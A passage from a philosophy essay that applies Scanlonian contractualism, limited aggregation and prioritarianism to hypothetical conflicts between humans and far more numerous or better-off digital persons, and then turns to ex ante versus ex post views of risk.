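Suppose A wants to reject a principle that permits the rescuer to save B and C rather than A. A has to count both B's and C's reasons for wanting rescue as reasons not to reject it, and reasons that bear on one person's decision add up in the usual way. For example, a father has more reason to go home early if his wife and his daughter both want him there than if only one does. B's reason balances A's, and C's reason remains, so A can't reasonably reject the principle.

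This shows that the rescuer *may* save the larger group, but it is harder to show that she *must*. Suppose W, X, Y and Z are on one rock and A, B and C are on another. W wants to reject a principle that lets the rescuer choose the three. The reasons of A, B and C all count against W's rejecting it, but W can't add the reasons of X, Y and Z to her own, since they aren't her personal reasons. So only the reasons against rejecting a principle add up.

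Scanlon's solution is to count the survival of X, Y and Z among the effects of W's rejection. If W rejects the principle, A, B and C will die but X, Y and Z will live, and the reasons of X, Y and Z counterbalance those of A, B and C. W's own reason is then unopposed. X, Y and Z can each argue the same way, so a rescuer who saves the smaller group wrongs all four people in the larger group.

Scanlon can now answer the point about a billion people. He thinks it implausible that your objection to drowning gets stronger because others are on your rock. But if the rescuer goes to the smaller group, she wrongs more people the larger the other group is.

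Otsuka might repeat his charge, since W's objection succeeds only because X, Y and Z are there. Scanlon can reply that contractualism never required us to ignore them, only that W's reason for rejecting the principle be her own. This reply is consistent, but it gives up much of what made the theory distinctive. When everyone has an equal claim to rescue, his contractualist now saves the same group as a utilitarian would, and he admits that the two theories now differ less.

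Zhang defends a similar conclusion by distinguishing between using numbers to justify a rule and including them in the rule's content. An individualist can't use numbers to justify a rule for choosing between people. But individuals may have personal reasons, which Zhang bases on an ideal of equal consideration, to want a rule that requires rescuers to take numbers into account.

### Parfit's cases

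Parfit thought the individualist restriction goes wrong even when there is no tie to break. The Stanford Encyclopedia reproduces three of his cases in which we can give either a large benefit to a woman we'll call Blue or smaller benefits to some number of other people.

| Case | If we do nothing | If we favour Blue | If we help the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Blue has 100 days of pain, the others 10 each | Blue has none, the others 10 each | Blue has 100, the others none |
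| Four | Everyone has 100 days of pain | Blue has none, the others 100 each | Everyone, including Blue, has 90 |
| Six | Everyone lives to 30 | Blue lives to 70, the others to 30 | Everyone, including Blue, lives to 35 |

In Case Three, utilitarians would treat the others if there were more than ten of them, since eleven people would together have 110 days of pain, compared with Blue's 100. Most of us would treat Blue. The individualist restriction supports this choice, because her 100 days are worse than anyone else's ten. Parfit accepts this answer but thinks the restriction explains it wrongly. In his view, Blue should come first because, without help, she would be much worse off than the others.

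Case Four tests his explanation by making everyone equally badly off at the start. Treatment would still spare Blue a hundred days of pain and each of the others only ten, so the restriction still implies that she should be treated, however many others there are. Parfit says this is clearly false. If he is right, the restriction does not explain why it was plausible to treat Blue in Case Three.

Case Six applies the same reasoning to years of life. Most people would find it incredible that Blue should get forty more years while a million others die at thirty. In a version with a patient called Jack, Parfit thinks we should give everyone five years rather than give Jack forty, even if there are only seven others, or perhaps six. With seven others, both options add forty years in total, but with six, spreading the benefit adds only thirty-five. So Parfit would accept a smaller total for the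 sake of a fairer distribution.

Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, concludes that people must be able to object on behalf of a group. He imagines doctors who could give either twenty more years of life to one person or five more years each to a thousand others. He thinks the thousand could complain that together they would miss out on 5,000 years. A contractualist will rightly say that no one person misses out on 5,000 years, but that doesn't make the answer to Case Six any easier to accept if only individual objections are allowed.

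Parfit's alternative is the *Contractualist Priority View*, on which people have stronger claims, and stronger grounds to reject a principle, the worse off they are. This explains why Blue comes first in Case Three, and it rightly gives her no advantage in the other two cases. But if the others can also add up their claims, extra weight for Blue only raises the number of people needed to outweigh her. If we counted each day of her pain five times, fifty-one people with ten days each would still outweigh her. Anyone who thinks Blue should come before *any* number of such people needs a limit on which claims can be added together.

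### Adding only claims that are close enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case in which one person will suffer agony for a hundred years unless a million people each suffer it for a hundred years less a day. Strict pairwise comparison favours the one person, because an extra day of agony is a serious harm. Yet it is hard to believe that the million should suffer instead. In 1998 Scanlon suggested that numbers can matter when a lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to a greater one.

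Philosophers call this kind of view *limited aggregation*. Alex Voorhoeve defends a well-known version in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). Roughly, we may add a claim to others only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes against. Enough cases of paraplegia could then outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could.

This view would protect living humans from many arguments for replacement. Suppose a trillion digital persons could each have a slightly more enjoyable afternoon if we let them use the power that keeps one hospital patient alive. Each of their claims is much too weak to be weighed against her claim to stay alive, so it doesn't matter that there are a trillion of them.

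But limited aggregation has trouble when there are more than two options. Suppose we can save one person's life, save a thousand people from paraplegia or save a million from losing a hand. Suppose too that losing a hand is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. The thousand then outweigh the one, and the million outweigh the thousand, but the one outweighs the million. Whatever we do, there seems to be something we should have done instead. (Anyone who thinks a hand *is* relevant to a death can add further steps, down to a finger or a bruise.)

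In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka finds a similar circle in views that never add claims. Suppose four people can't move their arms or legs, and we have three pills. One pill would restore both arms to any of the first three people. The fourth, Dora, would regain one limb for each pill she took. If we start by giving one pill to each of the first three, moving a pill to Dora would restore one limb to her but deprive someone else of two, so we shouldn't move the first pill, the second, or the third. But if we compare giving Dora all the pills with giving her none, she would regain three limbs, while each of the others would regain only two. Under pairwise comparison, we should then give her all three. Otsuka thinks this problem also threatens Scanlon's 1998 view.

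A defender of limited aggregation could avoid the first circle by letting the strongest claim present decide which others are relevant. While somebody's life is at stake, the hands are irrelevant, and we should save the thousand from paraplegia. But if another rescuer arrives and saves the dying person, we should abandon the thousand and save the million hands, although nothing has changed for either group.

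Even with only two options, adding equal claims to both sides can reverse the result. Suppose a thousand people who would each lose a hand outweigh ten who would become paraplegic. Now add to each side one person who will die without help. The two deaths balance, but the lost hands stop counting because they are now set against a death, while the cases of paraplegia still count. We should therefore switch to the side with the ten.

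These problems show how hard it is to say when claims are close enough, but they don't show that we should always add claims, since enough headaches would then outweigh a life. Zhang complains that Scanlon's 1998 book never explained what makes one harm relevant to another, and proposes that a headache is too trivial to count against someone's survival. Scanlon has no general account of how many lesser harms balance a greater one, though he says this problem isn't unique to contractualism.

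### Eight billion against eighty billion

We can avoid most of these difficulties by considering a case in which everyone faces the same loss. Suppose a solar storm is about to destroy both the farms that feed eight billion humans and the data centres that run eighty billion digital persons. Engineers on a distant space station have one shield, which can cover either the farms or the data centres. The engineers will survive either way. Each digital person has the same standing as a human and as much to lose by dying.

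| Procedure | Humans' chance of survival | Digital persons' chance | Expected number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 44 billion |
| Lottery weighted by numbers | About 9% | About 91% | About 73 billion |
| Tie-breaking | None | 100% | 80 billion |

The weighted lottery resembles one that Jens Timmermann proposes for the two boats. As Suikkanen explains it, the rescuer spins a wheel with a slot for each person, saves whoever comes up and then saves anyone in the same boat. A has a one-third chance, while B and C each have two-thirds. A wheel for the solar storm would have eighty-eight billion slots, eight billion of them for humans, which gives humans a one in eleven chance. Under the tie-breaking argument, each human's claim balances that of one digital person. That leaves the claims of seventy-two billion digital persons unbalanced, so the engineers must shield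 the data centres. Scanlon's new argument gives the same result.

Suikkanen rejects even Timmermann's lottery as contrary to our intuitions about rescue, and the same objection applies to a lottery here. If the engineers spin the wheel and a human comes up, they let eighty billion people die to save eight billion. The lottery may seem a reasonable compromise because everyone's presence makes a difference and nobody is without hope, but contractualists who would give Taurek's drug to the five without a lottery need a reason to hold one in this case.

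It might seem to be reason enough that the smaller group is the whole of humanity. But only personal losses count as complaints. If humans object that their projects will come to nothing and that everyone they love will die, the digital persons can say the same, and there are ten times as many of them. (If many are copies, rules against gaining priority by copying might discount some of them.)

Humans can't easily escape this result by denying that numbers count, because counting numbers often protects them. Suppose one digital person and eight billion humans all needed the shield. Taurek's coin toss would give humanity a 50 per cent chance of dying out to save one digital person, whereas the weighted lottery would make that extremely unlikely and tie-breaking would rule it out. The same goes for a small elite of digital persons whose claims are no stronger than ours. If we rely on numbers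 in these cases, we can't reject them when we are the smaller group.

### If the engineers would have to kill

Now suppose the storm threatens only the data centres, and the engineers can protect them only by releasing a gas that will kill every human. The eighty billion have the same reason to want rescue as before, but outnumbering us doesn't entitle them to our lives, any more than it entitles the five patients in the transplant case to one person's organs. Nobody's life would be secure under a principle that let people kill others whenever this would save a larger number.

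The answer is less clear if the engineers can deflect the storm from the data centres onto the farms. Scanlon thinks it seems permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track where it will kill one. He thinks the same even if the side track loops back, so that the trolley would reach the five if it didn't hit the one. Deflecting the storm looks like the same kind of act, with ten lives saved for each life lost. A contractualist could say that people have stronger reason to want protection from diverted storms than from diverted trolleys, but it is hard to see why they would. So the rule against killing may not protect humans when a threat to a larger group already exists and somebody can redirect it onto them.

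### If the humans hold the shield

The engineers had nothing to lose whichever side they chose. If the humans controlled the shield themselves, they would be more like David when he owns the drug. Scanlon's *Rescue Principle* requires us to make a slight or even moderate sacrifice to spare someone else something very bad. Elizabeth Ashford argues that contractualism supports a more demanding principle, under which we may have to give up most of our income, but her argument covers only sacrifices significantly smaller than the harm they prevent. Neither principle requires a person to die so that someone else can live. Each human could therefore refuse to give up the shield, even though a neutral rescuer would have to use it for the larger group.

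This permission depends on the humans having a fair claim to the shield. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, contractualists have to justify property too, and people who miss out can reject a system that distributes it very unequally. If the humans had seized the only shield from the people who built it, they couldn't appeal to their ownership of it. Digital persons could claim the same permission. If they controlled the shield, they could save themselves even if there were only a few thousand of them.

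### If the losses are unequal

Digital persons might have backups. Suppose the storm will destroy the data centres, but someone can restore all eighty billion digital persons next month with only a day's memories missing. Losing a day's memories seems too small a harm to count against someone's death. The engineers should then save the humans, however many digital persons there are.

A loss of ten years' memories is harder to dismiss. If it is relevant to a death, the answer depends on how many such losses equal one death. If it takes twenty, the eighty billion losses equal four billion deaths, and the engineers should save the humans. If it takes five, they equal sixteen billion deaths, and the engineers should save the data centres. The two sides are equal at ten. Nobody has a method for finding the right figure, and humanity's survival could depend on a small disagreement about it.

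Parfit's priority view might also support the humans' case. A typical human who dies in the storm might have had forty years of life, while a typical digital person might have had four hundred. The humans would then be worse off if they died, which would strengthen their claims. But they are outnumbered ten to one, so the engineers should save them only if each human's claim is more than ten times as strong as each digital person's. The gap between forty years and four hundred might make that large a difference, but Parfit doesn't say how much extra weight to give the worse off.

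### If the rivals don't exist yet

Finally, suppose the data centres are empty. The engineers can shield the farms, or they can shield the data centres and later use them to create eighty billion digital persons who would have wonderful lives. If people who never exist have no standing, nobody on the other side has a claim to weigh against even one human's. The engineers should then save the farms, even if only a single family still lived on them and the data centres could be used to create eighty trillion digital persons.

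If the numbers count, which group a rescuer should save could change soon after the first digital persons start running. Humans would outnumber four billion digital persons two to one, but once there were more than eight billion, a rescuer who counts lives equally would have to save the data centres. Whoever runs the company that makes digital persons could therefore determine who survives a later emergency by filling the data centres beforehand.

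Living people have a strong complaint against a principle that lets anyone create digital persons while both groups depend on a single shield. They can object before the company creates anyone, when the only people on the other side want to make digital persons or sell them computers. They could insist that the company build a second shield first, which would cost it money but wouldn't cause any deaths. If they wait until eighty billion digital persons are running, they can still blame the company, but the digital persons will have just as much reason to want the shield.

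## Beings who stand to gain more than any human

In the solar storm case, each digital person had about as much to lose as a human, but there were more digital people. A defender of replacement might have a stronger argument if a single digital person would gain more from our resources than any human would lose. The individualist restriction forbids adding up many people's small gains, so it doesn't protect us from a claim based on one person's enormous gain.

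### The utility monster

Nozick imagines a utility monster that gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. In a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, he says utilitarian theory seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, distinguishes this objection from the usual complaints that utilitarianism asks too much or violates rights. He thinks the distinctive worry is that one individual's interests could outweigh everyone else's.

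Nozick meant the monster as a problem for utilitarians, but strict pairwise comparison can favor it even more. Suppose the monster would gain 50 years of life if a thousand people each gave up 40. A utilitarian would protect the people, because together they would lose 40,000 years. Strict pairwise comparison considers only the strongest individual complaint, so it favors the monster, which has more years at stake than any one person. Scanlon's current view avoids this result, because the monster would have to consider all thousand people's reasons before rejecting a principle that protects them. But this helps humans only while they greatly outnumber the monsters.

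Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could make the utility monster real, and they call it a *super-beneficiary* because the older name is insulting. They also describe *super-patients*, whose moral status is higher than a human's, so the same headache would matter more if one of them had it. They argue that under most reasonable moral views, such beings could have stronger claims than ours to state aid and natural resources, which would leave less for us even if everyone respected everyone's rights.

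### How one being's claim could grow

Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes to superhuman welfare. One of them, rapid copying, adds claimants without strengthening anyone's claim, but most of the others can strengthen an individual's claim.

Speed is the clearest example of how a digital mind could gain more from resources than any human. On fast enough hardware, it might think thousands of times faster than we do, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Up to a point, doubling its speed would require about twice as much hardware. A mind that already exists could use extra resources this way, so its claim to them wouldn't depend on creating anyone.

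Such beings could also feel pleasure more often and more intensely. Human enjoyment fades through boredom and habit, and a designer could create minds without either. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal or mating improves them nearly as much. Engineers might build minds whose pleasures are at least as intense as the worst torments.

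Digital minds may also cost less to support, since they don't need food or housing. The savings could extend one mind's life or support more minds, and a contractualist has to know which. The other ways digital minds might gain more than humans depend more on what makes a life go well. For example, if friendship and achievement make a life go well, a digital mind might keep up more and deeper friendships than we can, or carry out far more elaborate projects.

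Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life. This difficulty matters less for contractualists than for utilitarians, because under pairwise comparison a super-beneficiary only needs to gain more than a human loses.

### A month of human life or a year for ten minds

In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year. They think this would be a powerful reason to favour the digital minds when energy is scarce.

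Suppose Irene is forty and has a store of energy that will last her 480 months, until she is eighty. Each time an engineer withdraws a month's supply, Irene will die a month sooner and ten digital minds will each live another year. If the engineer considers each withdrawal by itself, any one of the minds has a stronger complaint than Irene, because it stands to lose a year and she stands to lose only a month. It therefore makes no difference that there are ten minds.

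If the engineer reasons this way 480 times, Irene loses forty years and the minds gain 4,800 years between them. Whose complaint is strongest then depends on how the minds share those years. (We can assume that all the minds already exist, in storage if necessary, and that they have standing.)

| Who gets the energy | Gain for each mind | Irene's loss | Strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mind | 4,800 years | 40 years | The mind's |
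| The same ten minds every time | 480 years | 40 years | Each mind's |
| 120 minds | 40 years | 40 years | Equal |
| Ten different minds each time, 4,800 in all | 1 year | 40 years | Irene's |

A utilitarian who thinks a year is worth the same to anyone will favour the minds in every row, because the total never changes, but the contractualist verdict reverses between rows. In the bottom row, the engineer has taken forty years from Irene and given nobody more than one year, although each withdrawal looked justified at the time.

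She should have tested the principle that permits the withdrawals, not each withdrawal separately. Irene can add up the months she would lose under that principle, because they all come out of her own life, and they total forty years. If the withdrawals benefit 4,800 different minds, none of them gains more than a year. But if the same ten minds benefit every time, they can add up their years too, and each has a complaint twelve times as large as Irene's.

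Irene's protection in the bottom row isn't completely secure. If losing one year of life is serious enough to be relevant to losing forty, a contractualist who accepts limited aggregation may let the 4,800 losses outweigh hers. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that digital minds who die young when they could have lived for a very long time might have an especially strong claim to longer lives. One of the 4,800 could say that she would have lived 4,800 years with the whole store, so she loses 4,799 by sharing it. Under strict pairwise comparison, she would then get the whole store, and the other 4,799 minds would die along with Irene. This is Parfit's Case Six on a larger scale, and it seems to me a good reason to think that the size of a gain can't be the only thing that matters.

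### Who is worse off

If a super-beneficiary who already lives in bliss wants Irene's energy to make her own life even better, Irene is the worse off of the two, so Parfit's priority view favours Irene. Chappell thinks this view may explain much of our reaction to Nozick's utility monster, because we picture somebody who is doing well and wants more.

Chappell therefore imagines a *Negative Utility Monster*, NUM, who can't die and suffers terribly at every moment. Any resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare NUM a year of agony. Chappell finds it very plausible that NUM should get all the resources if nobody owns them yet. Giving priority to the worse off makes NUM's claim even stronger. Chappell mentions Theron Pummer's worry about a "Priority Monster", a being so much worse off than the rest of us that giving it the slightest relief would justify great harms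 to everyone else.

Contractualists should probably agree that NUM comes first when we distribute unowned resources. Defenders of replacement can't make much use of this, because they want successors with wonderful lives, and NUM could reasonably object to a principle that permitted his creation. But priority can also favour a digital mind who isn't suffering. A mind that an engineer is about to delete after one year of life has had much less than Irene has had at forty. The priority view helps Irene mainly against minds who have already lived a long time, or who will go on living comfortably without her energy.

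### A ceiling on gains

Chappell also suggests there may be a limit to how well off anyone can be. He thinks it would be irrational to give up fifty more good years for a gamble with an even chance of a hundred years or instant death. If a hundred years were worth twice as much as fifty, the gamble would be fair. He suggests that much of the value of a life comes from core projects that we can finish within a normal lifespan, so extra years are a minor bonus.

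If that is right, 480 years may be worth only slightly more than forty, but they would still be worth more, and a mind facing deletion hasn't finished any projects yet. Even a strict ceiling on that value would only make the two complaints equally strong. It would help Irene much more against a mind who had already lived for five hundred years.

A better reason for a ceiling comes from Scanlon's doubts about measuring complaints by well-being at all. Darwall reports that by 1982 Scanlon no longer thought the concept could play the role consequentialists gave it, and assessed principles by the "important" or "urgent" interests they affect. Imagine a being who would enjoy one symphony more than Irene has enjoyed her whole life. The being has an interest in hearing the symphony, but it isn't urgent, and she can't reasonably ask Irene to starve for it.

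The music lover might answer that we call her interest less urgent only because we can't feel what she feels. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the most efficient size for a mind happened to be ours. It would be just as suspicious if gains stopped being urgent exactly at the level of the best human life. But a contractualist can set the ceiling elsewhere, by asking whether a being has enough for a good life by that being's own standards. If the music lover has enough, Irene's need for food is more urgent. If the music lover would die or be wretched without the energy, a ceiling on pleasures doesn't address her claim. It wouldn't address NUM either, since, as Chappell says, we can't plausibly cap the badness of suffering.

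### What people already have

Irene may object that the energy belongs to her. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, owning something doesn't show that you have no duty to give it away. At most, it shows that other people may not force you to. Chappell also suspects that anyone who would refuse NUM because of who holds the resources is biased towards the status quo. He asks why NUM should suffer merely because we started out with the things NUM needs.

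But besides having had the energy first, Irene has organised her life around it, and without it she would lose her home and a future she has been counting on. A mind in storage has no such plans to lose. Being displaced is a personal burden, so it counts in Scanlon's test, and it makes taking the energy from Irene harder to justify than never giving it to her.

A principle that lets anyone take your livelihood whenever he would get more from it would also leave everyone insecure, even super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that welfare grows faster than resource use as minds get larger, in which case a few giant minds would get the most welfare from the available resources. A digital mind that took Irene's energy could then lose it to a larger mind, much as White could lose Grey's organ to the next patient.

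The comparison with White is imperfect because anyone might need an organ one day, but Irene will never be the one who gets the most from a unit of energy. A super-beneficiary therefore can't tell her that she also stands to benefit from the principle. This makes the principle harder to justify to Irene, while the fear of larger minds gives super-beneficiaries less reason to want it. Both points support letting everyone keep what they need to live, but not letting Irene keep enough for a thousand people while others die.

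### How much we would have to give

Scanlon's Rescue Principle requires moderate sacrifices to prevent something very bad, and Ashford's Stringent Principle requires great sacrifices for the same purpose. A contented super-beneficiary therefore can't use either principle to demand extra bliss, but a digital mind about to die can use them to demand help. Suppose Irene regularly receives enough energy for ten people and can live well on one person's share. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, the other nine shares would keep 1,080 digital minds alive. The Rescue Principle would require her to give up some of her surplus, and Ashford's principle might require nearly all of it.

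Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, argues that as things stand, contractualism demands nearly as much help for people in need as utilitarianism does, and that it would remain extremely demanding in any world we could realistically bring about. Hills (2010), in *Utilitarianism, contractualism and demandingness*, replies that utilitarianism is more demanding because it also imposes very strict duties to wild animals. Her reply would do little to show that contractualism demands less than utilitarianism for digital minds that, unlike most animals, have standing in Scanlon's theory.

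Even small sacrifices could ruin Irene if she had to make them without end. In *Relief from Rescue*, Thomson (2021) defends what he calls *aggregationism*, the view that when a person has many chances to rescue others at a small sacrifice, the large total of those sacrifices is relevant to what she may do. Despite its name, this view is compatible with the individualist restriction, because one person makes all the sacrifices. Irene could give up a month of her life to rescue somebody, but she wouldn't have to do it 480 times.

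She can also object that a principle requiring endless help leaves her no room for a life of her own, and so fails to respect her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that someone left to starve can also say we have failed to respect her. Nagel feared that in a world as unequal as ours, every principle of aid might be one that somebody could reasonably reject. Super-beneficiaries would make this conflict much worse, because huge numbers of them could need help and they could gain enormously from it.

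I think Irene can reject a principle that takes what she needs for a decent life, but she can't reject one that takes most of her surplus to keep others alive. Losing that surplus would still change human life a great deal. Shulman and Bostrom raise the same worry about a universal basic income. If digital minds multiply quickly and everyone gets an equal payment, the payment will fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government aims at equal benefits instead, most of the money will go to the minds with the lowest living costs, since the money that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

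### Agar's argument against creating them

One way to avoid these demands is not to create the beings who would make them. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues against creating *post-persons*, beings with a higher moral status than ordinary or "mere" persons. Post-persons are super-patients, in Shulman and Bostrom's terms, and Agar calls them "especially morally needy beings".

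The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that post-persons are possible, because he thinks that once you can reason well enough to be a person, reasoning better doesn't raise your moral status. Agar answers that there may be more than one threshold, as in a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. We already recognise three levels of status, for rocks, animals such as sheep, and persons. Since there seems to be no upper limit to reasoning, he thinks there is probably a fourth. If we can't describe it, that may be because anyone who fully understood post-personal reasoning could do it.

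Agar then argues that post-persons could be entitled to sacrifice us. Most people accept that in a *supreme emergency* we may sacrifice a few persons to save a great many, for example a few power plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. We don't accept sacrificing persons for a *supreme opportunity*, such as a great medical advance, although we do perform lethal experiments on monkeys for such advances. Agar suspects that persons are safe from these experiments only because nobody has a higher moral status. If post-persons did, they might be justified in experimenting on us to cure their own diseases. He thinks we could then complain about the choice to create them, but not about the experiments. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, he concludes that we should avoid the risk.

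Agar expects post-persons to leave us worse off overall, as humans have left monkeys worse off. Douglas replies in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012) that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons will always treat us as morality requires, which might include compensating us. Even without compensation, Douglas thinks the value of post-persons' lives might outweigh the harm to us. He imagines a world of animals without persons, and doubts that it would be wrong to add persons with rich lives just because the animals would be worse off. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) likewise objects that Agar's argument favours mere persons.

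Contractualists can accept Agar's conclusion without accepting his account of why we would be in danger. Scanlon bases standing on the capacity to assess reasons, and we wouldn't lose that capacity just because someone else had more of it. Post-persons would therefore have to justify lethal experiments to us, and the fact that monkeys can't reject such experiments doesn't show that we couldn't. Super-beneficiaries are a more serious threat than super-patients because they can have stronger complaints than humans without having higher status.

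The charge of bias also has less force against a contractualist. She considers the people who would be harmed but not beings who will never exist, because only the people have standing to complain. The value that Douglas thinks we would add to the world is impersonal, so it can't defeat their complaints.

Douglas's best point is that we might enhance people who already exist. They would have a personal reason to object to a ban on enhancement, and so would Ada, the artificial person who can reason and feel as we do, if she wanted faster hardware. Shulman and Bostrom recognize that existing individuals can gain from speed, so refusing to create super-beneficiaries wouldn't prevent Ada from becoming one. A contractualist could let her buy the hardware with her own money while denying that her new speed entitles her to Irene's food. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that when we create minds,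 we should favor ones whose preferences don't strongly conflict with the existing population's.

### Hong's case for keeping some humans

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, asks whether people who care only about well-being, and judge acts only by their consequences, can resist replacement. He supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much well-being as the human. Under a principle he calls *Beneficent Replacement*, swapping the human for the ten always makes the world better. Repeating the swap for each of a hundred humans leaves a thousand super-beneficiaries and no humans, which is the best outcome under this principle.

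Each swap raises both total and average well-being. Giving priority to the worse off doesn't rule out the swap either. If we take the square root of each individual's well-being, so that extra well-being counts for less the more somebody has, each of the ten super-beneficiaries still counts ten times as much as the human. Hong points out that a ceiling at the best human level also fails to rule out the swap, since ten lives at the ceiling add more value than one.

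His solution applies diminishing returns to groups. If *W*<sub>h</sub> is the total well-being of humans and *W*<sub>s</sub> that of super-beneficiaries, the value of the world is *g*(*W*<sub>h</sub>) + *g*(*W*<sub>s</sub>), where *g* rises more slowly as a group's total grows. Once super-beneficiaries have a great deal of well-being, a small gain for humans does more good than a much larger gain for super-beneficiaries.

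The best division of resources depends on *g*. If super-beneficiaries are a thousand times as efficient as humans, humans should get about 0.1 per cent of the resources when *g* is the square root and about half when it is the logarithm.

Hong supports his view with examples such as a choice between a nature reserve and a shopping mall. The reserve would give a hundred polar bears five units of well-being each, for a total of 500. The mall would give a thousand humans one unit each, for a total of 1,000, but would wipe out the bears. Many people would still choose the reserve.

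Hong admits that his theory's results depend heavily on what counts as a group. If each individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and super-beneficiaries form a single group, it again supports replacement. The theory can also favour adding one mediocre life to a tiny royal elite over doubling the well-being of a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Hong thinks we may have to accept some strange results for the sake of human survival.

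Even a version of the theory without these problems would not answer the contractualist's question. It is about when the world is better, which nobody can use as a ground for rejecting a principle, and it gives weight to the losses of groups as well as individuals. It could justify keeping a human population without giving Irene any reason to expect to be part of it. With the square root, the human share also shrinks as super-beneficiaries become more efficient, even though Irene still needs the same amount of food.

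### Dividing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. The first gives everything to humans, the second gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and the third gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian should think the third policy about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an ordinary human might find the third at least 90 per cent as desirable as the first, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. Hong notes that his square-root formula gives the same division if super-beneficiaries are ten thousand times as efficient as humans.

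Whether humans could reject the third policy depends on how much 0.01 per cent of total resources would be. If resources grew a millionfold, humans would have a hundred times what they have now. If resources grew only a thousandfold, humans would have a tenth of what they have now, and many could reasonably refuse to live in poverty beside such wealth. Resources must grow ten thousandfold just for a human population of the same size to have as much as it has now. So humans should ask for a guaranteed amount before they agree to a percentage, and they would also need a reliable way to protect it.

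Super-beneficiaries would find it hard to reject the policy if all of them were living well. If they took the humans' 0.01 per cent and shared it evenly, someone with 10,000 units of resources would get one more. Humans would lose everything, so they would have a much stronger complaint than even a being who could do wonderful things with one extra unit.

A digital mind about to die for lack of energy would have a far stronger complaint, particularly if humans had more than they needed. But if other digital minds were living in luxury on their 99.99 per cent share, she should ask them first, since they would lose less by saving her than a human who needed everything he had would. This reply fails if digital minds copy themselves until all of them are close to deletion, because no rich minds would be left to ask, and any human living in comfort would have more than the digital minds. The division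 is therefore hard to justify without limits on copying.

Shulman and Bostrom defend special provision for humans by comparing it with the expensive support that societies already give to the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. A contractualist would distinguish between these cases. A disabled person can reasonably reject a principle that lets others abandon her because her care costs more than other people's, and humans could likewise reject one that lets them be abandoned because digital minds cost less to support. The royal family can ask for enough to live on, but it can't insist on keeping its palaces while other people starve, and the same limit would apply to humans living alongside digital minds.

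## Objections to risk before and after the outcome is known

Tomas, who will die unless somebody builds machines that can cure him, had a stronger complaint than Ruth as long as the machines were safe. Suppose instead there is a 1% chance the machines will kill everyone and take over the planet. Tomas hopes the machines will serve humans, and he isn't proposing to sacrifice Ruth for better beings. Ruth will probably be fine, so it isn't obvious how strong her complaint is.

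Contractualists disagree about when to assess Ruth's complaint about a risk. On the *ex ante* view, it depends on her prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a 1% chance of losing forty years counts about as much as the certain loss of five months. On the *ex post* view, it depends on what happens to her, and in the simplest version its strength matches the severity of the harm she suffers.

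### One mine and a hundred workers

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, quotes a case devised by Sophia Reibetanz. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. If nobody removes it, exactly one of them will suffer a serious injury. Only you can find and remove the mine, but you would certainly catch pneumonia doing it, because the weather is bad and you are weak. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

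Suppose the pneumonia is a harm of 1 and the injury a harm of 10. Ex post, the injured labourer has a complaint of 10 if you stay in bed, and you have a complaint of 1 if you go out, so you should go out. Ex ante, each labourer has only a 1% chance of injury and so a complaint of 0.1. Your complaint of 1 is then the strongest, so you may stay in bed, even though you know that somebody will suffer much more than you would have.

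The ex ante result also depends on how many people work in the field. If there were only five labourers, each would have a 20% chance of injury and a complaint of 2, so you would have to go. With ninety-five more labourers, the explosion would be just as harmful, but you would no longer have a duty to prevent it. Reibetanz thinks that because we know there will be a victim, we should consider his complaint at full strength, and that it is ethically irrelevant that we don't know who he will be.

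### Why Scanlon changed his view

Scanlon took the ex post view in 1998. He worried about rules that are in everyone's interest beforehand but turn out terribly for a few people. For example, a rule might let doctors choose a tiny number of people at random for painful and dangerous experiments, without their consent. Nobody seems to have a serious ex ante complaint, because each of us would be far more likely to benefit from the research than to be chosen, but the experiments would clearly be wrong.

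The ex post view has trouble with more ordinary risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bob, who benefits all his life from living in a city with cars until a careful driver accidentally kills him. His death is much worse for him than giving up cars would be for anyone else. In a large city someone will eventually die this way, so the ex post view seems to forbid driving and almost every other useful activity that carries a risk.

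By 2013 Scanlon had moved to the ex ante view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, notes that Scanlon credited an early version of an article by Johann Frick. The published version, *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015), imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying but leaves the survivors unharmed. Most of us would choose the second vaccine, even though about a thousand children will die. An ex post contractualist seems to have to choose the first, since death is worse than a paralysed leg.

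Frick's argument starts with a single child, whom Rüger calls Ann. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same reasoning applies to every other child, so whatever happens, we can tell each of them that we did what was best for her, given what we knew.

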